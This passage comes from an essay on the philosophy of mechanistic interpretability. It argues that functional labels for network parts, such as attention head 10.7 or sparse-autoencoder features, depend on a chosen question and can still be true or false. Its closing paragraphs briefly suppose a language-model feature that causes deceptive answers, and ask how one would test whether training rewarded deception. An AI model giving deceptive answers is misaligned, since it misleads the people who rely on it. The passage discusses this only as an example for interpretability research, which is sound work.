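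Another possible restriction comes from the philosophy of representation. Williams argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) that a correspondence between a network's internal states and something in the world is not enough for representation, because such correspondences are everywhere. The system must also exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success. A similar requirement would exclude the strange translation, because the direct circuit outputs a copy of variable 2 and never uses variable 1 to get the answer.

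Neither restriction makes functions entirely independent of people. The paper itself says that good explanations should suit the goals, interests and background knowledge of their users. Its case for objectivity is therefore narrower than it first appears. Whether the network matches the algorithm is a matter of fact once someone has specified that algorithm, the permitted translations and the interventions.

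### Relative to a question, but still true or false

A functional label can depend on what researchers choose to explain and still be right or wrong about the network. Similarly, the shortest route depends on the destination, but someone who has chosen a destination can still be wrong about the route. Barack argues that scientists always ascribe functions to the brain within some theory, but that this need not cast doubt on the results. On Cummins's account, too, researchers choose to explain circulation, but whether the heart pumps doesn't depend on their choice.

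The table applies this to head 10.7.

| Question | Proposed answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| How does the head affect the correct name in IOI sentences? | It raises the name's logit | False |
| How does the head affect the correct name in IOI sentences? | It lowers the name's logit | True |
| What general operation does it perform on ordinary text? | It suppresses overconfident copying | Well supported |
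| Which effect led training to produce it? | Suppressing overconfident copying | Plausible, but needs evidence from training |

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to how researchers divide a network into parts. A larger SAE often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and many researchers see this as a problem because they assume the network has one true set of features. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without expecting any one level to be the correct one. Williams and colleagues recommend judging each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A coarse set of features might be better for controlling a model's tone, and a finer set for detecting a particular kind of deception.

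This position lets an analyst rescue a failed label by narrowing the question until the label fits. "Detects deception" might become "detects deception in these 50 prompts", which is true but of little use. To prevent this, the analyst should state the question before seeing the results. The question also has to be clear enough to have an answer, and "What makes the model truthful?" may not be.

Making labels relative to a question settles some disputes. "Negative name mover" and "copy suppression head" don't contradict each other, because they are answers to questions of different scope. Labels aren't arbitrary just because people choose the variables, since a label can still fail a test that its author chose. Two SAEs can both be useful even if they divide a network's activity differently.

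It doesn't settle which translations between a network and an algorithm to allow, whether gradient descent counts as selection, or how to choose between explanations that fit equally well. It also leaves open whether a label should describe what a part does now or why training produced it. A feature labelled "deception" might cause deceptive answers today even though it formed because it helped the model predict dialogue in novels. Ablation could support the claim about today's answers, but a claim that training rewarded deception would need evidence from training.
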